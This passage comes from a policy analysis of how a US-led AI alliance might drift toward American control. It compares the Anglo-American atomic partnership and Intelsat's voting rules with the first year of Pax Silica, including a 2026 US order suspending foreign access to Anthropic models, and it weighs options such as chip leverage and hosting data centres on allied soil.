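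The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 may also explain this change, because it made American leaders keener to pool scientific work with their allies. It probably helps explain the timing. But Sputnik was an equally good reason to help every NATO member, and Britain was the only ally that met the condition in the amended law.

The reason Britain's weapons made the difference is less clear. American designers may have hoped to learn from British ones, which would have made Britain's contribution more valuable. Sharing also did less harm to American interests once Britain had the bomb, since the United States could no longer keep it from becoming a nuclear power. For an ally deciding whether to build its own AI model, the reason affects how good that model must be. It has to be good enough for the leader to learn from if that is why the leader would share, but a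 somewhat weaker model would do if the ally only needs to show that withholding achieves little.

| Date | What Britain had to offer | What Britain got |
|---|---|---|
| 1942, before the chain reaction | Ideas the Americans were still absorbing | An unwritten promise to share everything |
| Early 1943 | Little that the Americans lacked | Almost no information |
| August 1943 | Scientists, and support in the wider war | The consent clause and exchange on research, but little on plants |
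| 1946 | Half of the new uranium ore | A refusal to help with reactors, then the McMahon Act |
| 1948 | A stockpile of uranium ore | Nine areas of exchange, but no consent clause |
| 1958 | Tested atomic and hydrogen bombs | Weapon designs |

The terms Britain got mostly depended on the value of what it could offer, except in August 1943, when it got much better terms at Quebec than six months earlier although its scientific position had hardly improved. Roosevelt needed Churchill's cooperation in the rest of the war, which probably mattered more than anything Tube Alloys could supply. The equal split of ore also gained Britain nothing at first, and became useful only when the American programme began to run short of ore.

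### Intelsat's first terms

Intelsat also began with a large American lead. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that in the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. The government wanted a quick success and more influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that would mainly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress authorised a new private corporation, Comsat, to set up a global system with other nations. Telecommunications companies and the public each held half its shares, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. The company began work in February 1963, according to its anniversary booklet (COMSAT, 1978).

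European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and negotiated as a group instead. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

The governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964, and the text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member had a quota, based on forecasts of international telephone traffic, that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat had 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, France and Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, and twelve smaller members shared the rest. On the initial budget of $200 million, Comsat would pay $122 million and Britain $16.8 million.

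Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent, but the treaty's nineteen quotas add up to 100 only if it is 61.0. This matters because later members could take up to 17 percent, which would reduce existing members' quotas in proportion. Comsat's 61.0 percent would then fall to about 50.6, still a majority, whereas 60.1 percent would have fallen to 49.9.

Comsat could therefore win any ordinary vote by itself, provided that other members with at least 8.5 votes attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and charges for using the satellites, needed at least 12.5 votes besides Comsat's. The European members had 30.5 votes, while Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5, so Comsat needed some European support. But if members had not agreed after sixty days on budgets, contracts, launches or the type of satellite for the first global system,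 Comsat needed only 8.5 extra votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly enough, and Britain alone was 0.1 short.

The Banzhaf index shows what the sixty-day rule meant if the Europeans always voted together and the other three allies did the same.

| When members vote | Comsat | European group | Canada, Japan and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sixty days | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| After sixty days | 60% | 20% | 20% |

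On these matters a united Europe could delay the United States for two months, but after that Europe could block it only by winning over one of the other three allies. Comsat's advantage shrank as new members diluted the three allies' votes, because it then needed at least one more partner. Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously, but as with the IMF's board, unanimity doesn't show who had the influence.

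Comsat, the largest shareholder, also managed the system, so it wrote many of the proposals it later voted on. It prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, selected contractors and signed contracts in its own name, although the committee of members had to approve any contract above $500,000.

The agreement gave members free use of most inventions from the joint work, except those for launchers. The American government controlled the rockets the whole system depended on, so it could be fairly generous with satellite technology without enabling its partners to launch a rival system.

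### How the United States gave up its majority

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The interim agreement required a conference on permanent arrangements, and everyone expected the American technological lead to have shrunk by then. Forethought says the Americans wanted to keep the interim terms for as long as possible. The Americans got early influence over the choice of satellite in return for less influence later.

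The Americans had a strong position in the new talks. The interim agreement stayed in force until another replaced it, so if the talks failed, Comsat would keep its majority. A new agreement also needed approval from members with two-thirds of the quotas, so the United States could veto any agreement that took away its control.

The Intelsat talks began in February 1969. Japan and Australia, which the Americans had brought in to balance the Europeans, proposed the compromise that allowed the talks to progress. Governments settled the text in May 1971 and opened it for signature that August. It took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than planned. More than sixty states had joined by then.

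| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Fixed quotas, diluted by new members | Each member's share of use |
| American votes | 61.0%, with a minimum of about 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Important decisions | Comsat's votes plus 12.5, or 8.5 after a delay | Two-thirds of votes from at least four Governors, or all but three Governors |
| American veto | On every decision | None by itself |
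| Manager | Comsat | Comsat on a temporary contract, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Members' separate systems | Contrary to the plan for a single system | Members had to consult Intelsat first, but it could only make recommendations |

Under the new terms in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), each member's ownership and payments depended on how much it used the satellites. Its representative on the board, called a Governor, also had votes based on that use, up to 40 percent of the total. The agreement divided any votes above that limit equally among the other Governors, which helped the smallest ones most. Every state also had one vote on general policy in a second body, the Assembly of Parties.

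With a two-thirds threshold, a 40 percent cap alone would have let the United States veto proposals, as it let A do in the example bloc. Intelsat's drafters avoided this by also letting a proposal pass if all but three Governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of twenty, seventeen Governors could overrule the United States, so it needed at least three allies to block a proposal.

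Comsat's ownership share then fell gradually as other countries' traffic grew. Under the operating agreement, which the Macao Government Printing Bureau reprints, Intelsat recalculated each member's share every March from the previous six months' use. If American use stayed at 61 units while everyone else's grew from 39 to 183, the American share would drop from 61 to 25 percent. Once its votes had fallen below one-third, the United States could no longer stop the others from reaching two-thirds without it.

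Comsat continued to manage Intelsat after losing its voting majority, because the new agreement gave it a management contract for up to six years, until early 1979. At first, Intelsat's Secretary General could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but had no authority to take part in them or supervise the company. Looking only at the votes in 1973 would therefore have missed much of the remaining American influence.

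### What the theories predicted

| Theory | Prediction | Atomic partnership | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic theory of alliances | The leader pays most and the others free-ride | The United States paid most, but shut Britain out, so Britain paid for its own programme | The United States paid most, but the others paid for what they used |
| Autonomy-security model | A junior member gets better terms when the leader needs it more | Mostly right, except at Quebec | Partly right; terms improved, but the others still relied on American technology |
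| Hegemonic stability, benevolent leader | The leader supplies the order and bears much of the cost | Mostly wrong after 1945 | Partly right, though the leader also recovered its costs |
| Hegemonic stability, coercive leader | The leader sets the rules and makes the others contribute | Mostly right from 1946 to 1957 | Right about many of the early rules, wrong about the later ones |

The economic theory wrongly predicts free-riding in both the wartime atomic partnership and Intelsat, because the leader could exclude its partners. This result is consistent with the joint-product model.

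Hegemonic stability theory has a different problem. The United States treated Britain harshly over atomic energy and fairly generously over satellites, less than twenty years apart, so calling it a benevolent or a coercive power can't explain the difference. The explanation has to include what the United States wanted from each partnership, which is closer to the autonomy-security model.

### Why control tightened in one case and loosened in the other

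Intelsat's members were valuable to the United States even though they had little satellite technology. Every satellite call needs an earth station at both ends, and other countries had to build those stations or let Americans build them. A telephone network is also worth more when more people can use it, whereas a bomb is usually worth less to its owner when other countries have one too. Britain was in a weaker position in the atomic partnership because, once the Americans had its ideas, they needed its help with little except uranium.

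Commercial demand thus explains much of this, but not why the United States gave its partners votes. AT&T could have served the profitable routes between America and Europe without giving them votes. The government also wanted a success against the Soviet Union in developing countries, and imposing a system on those countries would have undermined this. Later events support this explanation. Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001, after fibre-optic cables and rival satellites had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the American political motive.

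Other members' growing use of Intelsat explains at most part of Comsat's loss of its majority. The interim quotas did not change with use, and the limit on new members kept Comsat above half, so no amount of foreign traffic could have ended its majority under those rules. The Americans lost it through negotiation, and growth in other countries' traffic reduced their share only afterwards. But the expectation of that growth may have made the old quotas harder to defend.

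Secrecy explains what the United States withheld. American officials were most reluctant to share plant designs with Britain and rockets with Intelsat, and both had obvious military uses. But secrecy doesn't explain the timing well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb with the British team, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. If fear of leaks had determined American policy, the United States should have been even less willing to share in 1958 than in 1946.

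Secrecy may also have hurt Britain indirectly. The entry in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) cites a 1954 British publication of the Quebec Agreement. Most members of Congress voted on the McMahon Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised, and might have exempted Britain if they had known.

The 1962 Act directed Comsat to work with other countries, while the 1946 McMahon Act barred officials from doing so. But American officials had already restricted information in 1943, and Truman refused Attlee's request in the spring of 1946, before Congress passed the McMahon Act. The Act made these existing restrictions much harder to reverse. Even when the Americans needed British uranium, they could offer only what the Act allowed, and Britain had to wait until 1958 for Congress to change it.

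The best explanation seems to be that the United States expected to need Intelsat's members for years, but thought it could manage without Britain once it had the bomb. This conclusion is tentative because the two technologies differed in many ways, and two cases can't show how much each difference mattered.

### Where AI differs

In both partnerships, negotiators could separate what the members shared from what the leader kept. The atomic partners shared research but not plant designs, and Intelsat's members shared satellites but not rockets. An AI model is harder to divide this way because the same weights can help a hospital write letters and an army plan an attack. If officials see the model mainly as a weapon, they may restrict all of it. Forethought suggests setting access by member, with a few founding members getting full access to the technology and a larger group getting more limited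 access.

AI also lacks much of the network effect that made Intelsat's members valuable. An American company's model doesn't become much better for American users when a Dutch hospital subscribes to it. Foreign customers bring revenue, and a common system would help American firms sell related products, but neither benefit depends on foreign governments' cooperation as much as a satellite network did.

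Junior members have more to offer in other respects. Forethought notes that the United States had little need of its allies' technology for satellites but depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for AI. The leader also needs new chips and lithography machines every year, which makes them different from Britain's uranium stockpile. The junior members' advantage would weaken if the United States already had enough chips to develop the systems it wanted.

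Agreement on Intelsat's interim terms also depended on a shared belief that the American lead would shrink. The Europeans could accept bad terms because they expected to be stronger at the next negotiation. If the American lead in AI grows instead, the junior members will have less to bargain with when they renegotiate, and Forethought accepts that the United States may then be less willing to give up influence. A promise to renegotiate would help the junior members only if it also settled some of the later terms in advance.

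AI is also moving much faster. If AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, it would grow more than two-thousandfold over eight and a half years, the time between Intelsat's interim agreement and the start of its permanent terms. A sixty-day delay like the one Europe could impose on a decision would do far more harm in a field where a new model may be out of date within a year. Britain needed twelve years after the McMahon Act to regain full sharing, and it was trying to match a weapon that already worked in 1945. An ally that lost access to frontier AI would be trying to catch up with systems that kept improving.

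Private ownership of AI companies might slow the bloc's leader down. The American government owned the Manhattan Project and created Comsat specifically for the satellite project. It also kept a role in overseeing how Comsat carried out the law, as the company notes in an earlier anniversary booklet. Today's AI companies existed before any such project and compete with one another. Before the United States could promise its allies a share of a joint system, it would have to buy these companies' cooperation or compel it.

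AI companies could help or hurt the junior members. They want foreign customers, so they have a reason to oppose a modern McMahon Act. No such industry existed when the original passed in 1946. But the companies may also be reluctant to let foreign governments vote on their products. In the 1960s Washington dealt with a similar problem by creating Comsat before AT&T had built its own global satellite system. Doing that now would be much harder because several companies already sell AI models around the world.

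## Reading the record of the US-led AI partnership

Pax Silica, the supply-chain partnership that the United States launched in December 2025, is the closest thing today to an allied AI bloc. We can check its first year for the three signs of drift: changes in policy outcomes, terms of access and rules. Most of the record consists of non-binding statements, so governments' actions matter more than the statements they signed.

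### What the members signed in December 2025

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026): the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Netherlands, which has the lithography monopoly, joined only in June, six months after the launch. Some accounts, including Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica*, count both countries as founders, which obscures the Dutch delay.

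NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the declaration, which is mostly a list of beliefs and intentions. The signatories recall President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. They agree that it is important to coordinate enforcement of their own technology rules, and they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They don't define a trusted partner or say who decides which countries qualify. The declaration also has no voting rule, budget, penalty or procedure for leaving, so any control the United States has over the group is informal.

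These terms were looser than earlier American policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited AI chip exports according to the buyer's country, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Pax Silica a reversal and notes that it so far has no licensing requirements.

American officials have been fairly open about what their government would choose if it acted alone. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI and promoted exports of American technology (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June the administration still opposed working with international bodies on AI frameworks, although a State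 Department official saw some value in coordinating with allies on practical harms.

### Eighteen days without the models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

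Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how the order came about. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Within about 24 hours, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

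The order treated allies and adversaries alike. It put a British hospital in the same category as a Chinese army laboratory, six months after Britain had signed a declaration about access for trusted partners. No public account mentions Washington consulting an ally first, though Britain had relevant evidence from its AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

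The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The government had approved Mythos 5's return to a set of American organisations on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still discussing access for its other partners, domestic and foreign (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). A few days' delay did little harm, but some American users regained access to Mythos 5 before any foreign users did.

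In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the American government expanded early access to its most capable models, along with staff, computing and advance access to its threat reports. It made no comparable promise to any allied government. This advantage may outlast the order, since Washington can now expect to learn what a new model can do before its allies do.

It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Rasser explains that the government relied on a 2018 export law, even though the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on American servers. A customer sued on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later without settling the question, so an ally can't assume that a court would stop the next order.

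Allies did not have equal access before June either. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that European institutions had openly asked for access to Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. The article, which draws on Politico, describes the decision about access as Washington's.

### The EU joins while the models are off

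The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the EU on 25 June, while both models were still unavailable in Europe. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined the same week. Agence Europe seems to have reported the member states' approval by early June, before the order, so the dates don't fit very well with the idea that the order frightened the signatories into seeking American favour.

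The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, while infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, translated from the French site Mediapart, says it places all 27 member states in "advanced vassalage". Both claim more than the declaration supports. The EU did not agree to change any law, and it was not guaranteed access to any model.

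The Dutch case is more informative because the Netherlands had a specific dispute with Washington. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister announced his country's entry during a visit to Washington, where he was also lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill that would restrict ASML's business in China. The Dutch joined without dropping their objection or getting a promise that the bill would fail.

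The members received modest benefits in June. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, announced $50 million for an application to speed up shipments of AI goods, a training programme with Stanford University and a planned economic zone in Kazakhstan. The five largest American AI investors expected to spend more than $50 million an hour in 2026. The United States is not paying for everyone, as A did in the public-good model.

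Thirty-five governments also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity that month. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which overstates the wording. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories "support the adoption" of policies that promote innovation and "aim to champion" a pro-growth regulatory environment. In February, according to ANI, Helberg had described a similar agreement with India as a pledge to "adopt and mainstream" such regulation. The United States thus gained many more signatories for its approach, but with a weaker commitment.

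### The draft letter

China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, joined both. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, which The Indian Express covers in detail. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, arguing that a country could not combine Pax Silica with initiatives whose expectations conflicted with America's. An American official said countries that joined China's body would lose their place.

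If Washington sent this letter and acted on it, the bloc's rules would change significantly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Pax Silica* that the framework is non-binding. The letter was an attempt to make it binding by adding an exclusivity condition, which the other members had never agreed to. But the draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out whether officials would send it or revise it first, so it is evidence of what some American officials wanted in August rather than of anything the bloc did.

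In September the United States agreed to its own AI dialogue with China. This doesn't contradict the letter, because talking to a rival is different from joining its organisation. But it means the United States can settle AI questions directly with China while its allies wait to hear the result.

### What changed in San Francisco

On 15 November ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven original signatories plus the Emirates, Qatar and India, so most of Pax Silica's 25 members had not signed.

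The United States wanted to turn the partnership into a wider economic security pact. EU countries had objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Comparing the final text in Tulsa Today with the December text shows part of what the United States got and what it didn't.

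| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership | Recalls Trump's call for the United States to lead | No such clause |
| Access to technology | Members will "endeavor" to provide it to trusted partners | Members recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access" |
| Enforcement | Coordination of members' own policies | The same, reaffirmed |
| What to protect | Sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, undefined | Broad definitions of both, covering materials, know-how, ports, energy and digital platforms |
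| Organisation | None | Working groups, with five proposed |
| Name for the technology | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence, with a footnote |

The footnote states that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the American government has used the new name since Trump ordered the change. The allies accepted his term but kept their own meaning, so neither side gave up much.

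The changes to access and protection matter more. The November text doesn't cancel the December one, but the members have now described what they should protect in much more detail than what they should receive. A technology counts as sensitive if, for example, it could give a hostile actor "undue economic leverage" over the members. Dutch machines, Belgian germanium and American model weights might all qualify.

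Nobody has yet decided what does qualify. The declaration is non-binding and allots no funds or production, according to Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws partly on the Financial Times, adds that there is no common control list or binding export regime. The working groups could produce such a list and regime. An observer should find out who chairs them and who writes the first drafts, because that is how the United States gets much of its influence at the IMF.

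Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within about a week (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) still described the signatories as the United States and nine partners. That could mean the Europeans were holding out, but the article, from a small website, may have been describing the original ceremony. It also mentions a proposed $250 million fund and open questions about who would finance and monitor it.

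### Scoring the year

| Event | Who decided | Whom they consulted | What allies received | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Seven governments, led by the United States | The EU, Canada and Taiwan attended as guests | An intention to share technology | No |
| Order on the Anthropic models, 12 June | US Commerce Department | No ally, as far as public accounts show | The loss of two models | Yes, Anthropic |
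| EU entry, 25 June | European Commission | EU member states | A place in the group | No |
| End of the order, 30 June | US government | Anthropic and Amazon | Fable 5 at once, Mythos 5 after some American users | It released Anthropic from the order |
| Draft letter, August | State Department officials | Unknown | A warning, if they sent it | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Ten governments | EU countries objected beforehand | Working groups | No |

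The United States made the only binding decision in the table alone, under its own law, and later withdrew it alone. That decision took a leading model away from every member in an afternoon. Everything the members decided together was voluntary, so someone who studied only the joint texts would wrongly conclude that the bloc hardly constrains anyone.

We can score each sign of drift from 0 to 3. A 0 means no movement toward American preferences, 1 means easily reversible movement, 2 means movement likely to last, and 3 means movement that the junior members could no longer undo.

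| Sign | Toward American preferences | Against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy outcomes | 35 governments endorsed pro-growth regulation in general terms | No known change of law as a result; some members called for mandatory testing | 0 |
| Terms of access | The order, the staged return of Mythos 5 and the American government's early access | The order lasted 18 days | 1 |
| Rules | A wider scope and working groups, on American initiative | No binding rule; allies changed some of the wording | 1 |

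These scores involve judgement. Someone who thinks early access to new models will decide who controls AI might give the second row a 2. The third row's score would also rise to 2 if Washington sent the August letter and expelled a country for ignoring it.

### How much of this was there from the start

Much of the American influence in this record is older than the bloc. The 2018 export law, the American companies and the location of their servers were in place when the seven governments signed. The June order was the first dramatic use of this power over AI models, but it had not grown since December. American power was closer to dominance from the start, though the allies had perhaps not fully noticed.

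The founding was also American. The State Department designed the partnership, convened the first summit in Washington and put the President's name in the text. Junior members that joined later could sign or stay out, but there is no sign that any renegotiated the declaration. The San Francisco text moved slightly away from the United States on this measure by dropping Trump's name.

Drift in the strict sense is therefore limited to the wider scope, the American government's new privileges with Anthropic, and an exclusivity condition that may never take effect. All three concern what Washington could do later more than what any ally has given up so far.

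### Evidence that the allies are not drifting

The government's decision to lift the June order is weaker evidence of allied influence than it looks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration, and no ally appears as a party to it. Foreign customers may have mattered indirectly. Anthropic says that 80 percent of its consumer use is overseas, according to *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article in The Straits Times. The United States therefore had good commercial reasons to restore access even if no allied government complained.

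The EU's defence of its own laws is better evidence, though the timing matters. In June 2025 a Commission spokesperson said that the EU would not adjust how it applied its digital laws to suit other countries' requests (Agence Europe's *Under pressure from US, European Commission continues to deny any relaxation*). Pax Silica was still half a year away, so this statement shows what the EU wanted beforehand. In May 2026 the Commission also dismissed American criticism of its technology sovereignty plans (Agence Europe's *European Commission warns Trump administration that future legislative package on tech sovereignty*, 2026), and it adopted them shortly before signing.

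The EU went further after joining. By October it had opened its first enforcement actions under the AI Act, asking providers of advanced models for information on safety, according to UA.News' *Dublin Declaration on sovereign AI in the EU presented*. Most such providers are American, so if membership had made the EU more deferential, enforcement is one of the first places we would expect to see it. The Dublin Declaration, a set of political commitments to invest in European AI, would improve Europe's outside option if governments fund those commitments.

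On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and for governments to consider a new international body to verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their position is very far from the American one. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, the Netherlands, and two founding members of Pax Silica, Australia and Singapore.

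But it was only a statement. If we discount the 35 signatures on the American text because they commit nobody, we have to discount these too. The United Kingdom, France, Japan and India also did not sign, and we can't tell whether any of them stayed out to please Washington. Britain's prime minister said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement himself, which doesn't suggest deference. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a further declaration issued in November, is milder because it pairs collective responsibility for safety with wide adoption, which Washington also wants.

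The September statement is most useful as a baseline because it records Australia's and Singapore's support for mandatory testing. Eight weeks later, both countries signed a declaration whose first proposed working group is on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". If they quietly drop mandatory testing after that group reports, while similar countries outside Pax Silica keep it, that will be fairly good evidence of a concession.

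### Emergency, feud or strategy

The June order may have been a response to a real emergency. Officials believed that someone had got past the safeguards of a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and in that situation a government might well act before consulting its allies. The Economist article suggests that officials probably wanted to shut the models off for everyone and used the rule on foreigners to do it. If so, the order is weak evidence of how Washington regards its allies.

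Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. These claims count against a real emergency, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. But even a real emergency wouldn't explain why American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, unless officials trusted domestic users more or could check on them more easily.

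The order may also have come from a feud between the administration and Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on the use of its models. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his own argument doesn't depend on it. If a feud does explain the order, it should be weak evidence of how a different president would treat allies, or how this one would treat a different company.

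This administration's style can't explain everything, because American governments of both parties have restricted allies' access to important technology. The Economist article lists nuclear weapons, cryptography and the F-22 fighter, which the United States kept for itself while selling allies the F-35. The Diffusion Rule is a more recent case. This administration seems to differ in how abruptly it acted, and perhaps in using export law against a model that never left American servers.

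Shared fear of China is a rival explanation for the texts. Japan and Australia have their own reasons to want minerals from outside China and would probably have signed something like Pax Silica whoever proposed it, which would be convergence. Fear of China explains Kazakhstan less convincingly, since it joined both sides.

### Which theory fits which event

| Event | Theory that fits best | What fits badly |
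|---|---|---|
| Founding and growth of Pax Silica | Autonomy-security: members offer minerals, chips and support in the hope of access | They have conceded little policy so far |
| June order | Coercive leadership, made easy by control of the servers | The United States demanded nothing from its allies in return |
| End of the order | Gowa's argument that a leader holds back to protect future dealings | A domestic settlement explains it equally well |
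| EU entry | Autonomy-security, on cheap terms for both sides | The EU got no guarantee of access |
| Draft letter | Coercive leadership: exclusion as a penalty | Officials may never have sent it |
| San Francisco Declaration | Bargaining, with small gains on each side | The hard questions are still open |

The table leaves out Olson and Zeckhauser's theory because the members have hardly any shared budget to free-ride on. If the $250 million fund goes ahead, its list of contributors would be the first real test of who pays.

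Pax Silica grew from seven members to 25 and asked almost nothing of them, even as the American lead in computing was growing. This fits poorly with the prediction of Stone and colleagues, who expect a leader with a large advantage to form a small group and ask a lot of it. The August draft and the ten-member declaration could be the start of a narrower and more demanding group. Or the United States may need minerals and markets from many countries and have little use for deep commitments from most of them.

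Kazakhstan should help decide between the coercive account and the autonomy-security one. It has something the United States badly wants and could turn to China instead, so the autonomy-security model predicts that it will keep both memberships or win substantial concessions for giving one up. If it leaves the Chinese body and gets nothing in return, the coercive account would be more plausible.

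### What one year can prove

Suppose at first that the bloc is equally likely to be drifting or to have been dominated from the start. Suppose also that a drifting bloc had a 50 percent chance of producing something like the June order, and a bloc dominated from the start had a 40 percent chance. (These numbers are invented.) The order then raises the probability of drift only from 50 to 56 percent, because either kind of bloc could easily have produced it. If Washington sent the August letter and expelled a member under it, and that were three times as likely in a drifting bloc as in a dominated one, the probability of drift would rise to 79 percent.

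The precedents also suggest that a quick verdict would be unreliable. A year after the Quebec Agreement, Britain seemed assured of full collaboration, and a year after Intelsat's interim agreement, Comsat's majority looked permanent, but both expectations proved wrong.

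## Choosing safeguards against drift and counting their cost

If a quick verdict is unreliable, junior members can't wait for proof of drift before they protect themselves. The calculation with one issue, p, suggests three ways to do it. B can improve its outside option, which lowers S and raises the lowest policy it will accept. It can make its contribution worth more to A, which raises V and the highest policy A will accept. Or it can raise K, which is what A would lose by breaking an agreement in addition to B's help. A keeps the agreement as long as p² ≤ V + K.

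### Trading chips for guaranteed access

In May 2026, Forethought proposed that the allies keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in exchange for continued access to frontier AI. The allies should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. Access alone might keep the allies prosperous, because AI creates most of its value in combination with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.

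The promise would have to come from the American government. According to Winter-Levy and his coauthors, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June order, and the order immediately overrode that decision.

This bargain raises V if A had expected to get the chips regardless of what it did. Its drawback is that the allies must be ready to stop profitable sales to their own protector. It fails if A no longer needs many new chips. If A's computing grows 3.3 times a year, as the world's has, a year's deliveries provide 2.3 times as much computing as A already has. If growth slows to 20 percent, they provide only a fifth as much, and the threat to withhold them is much weaker.

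Forethought thinks the allies also need an alternative partner to the United States, and that China is the only candidate. They would have to threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which Forethought admits is far beyond what politicians now consider acceptable. American law may also block such sales. Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American controls on Chinese chipmakers, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). After that, the United States could extend its jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology.

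Two of Forethought's other suggestions have mixed effects. The first is to adopt American AI widely, so that cutting off an ally costs the companies more. But adoption also makes the ally more dependent. If it raises V from 0.36 to 0.40 and S from 0.64 to 0.81, the highest policy that A will accept rises only from 0.60 to 0.63, while the lowest that B will accept falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The second is to buy large stakes in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. A shareholder may influence a company's commercial decisions, but the company would still have to obey an export order.

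### Putting the computers on allied soil

A junior member could also build secure data centres with a frontier company in return for guaranteed access. Forethought thinks the company would benefit too, by gaining a stronger position against its own government. Hosting raises K if A's companies would lose the servers in a dispute. It also improves the host's outside option if the host can keep the chips and run an open-weight model on them.

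Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that chips and data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost $275 billion to $300 billion, or roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. An American company might pay for much of this, but the host would still have to find the electricity.

The main weakness is legal. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) points out that a government with authority over the company that owns a model has authority over the model wherever it runs. In June 2026 Anthropic's two models went offline everywhere, so servers in Abu Dhabi would not have helped the Emirates. Owning the building also does little to reduce legal exposure through the chips. Brookings notes that Japan's Noetra project will remain exposed to American jurisdiction because it plans to use Nvidia hardware.

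Hosts also take on physical risk. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which served customers from many countries.

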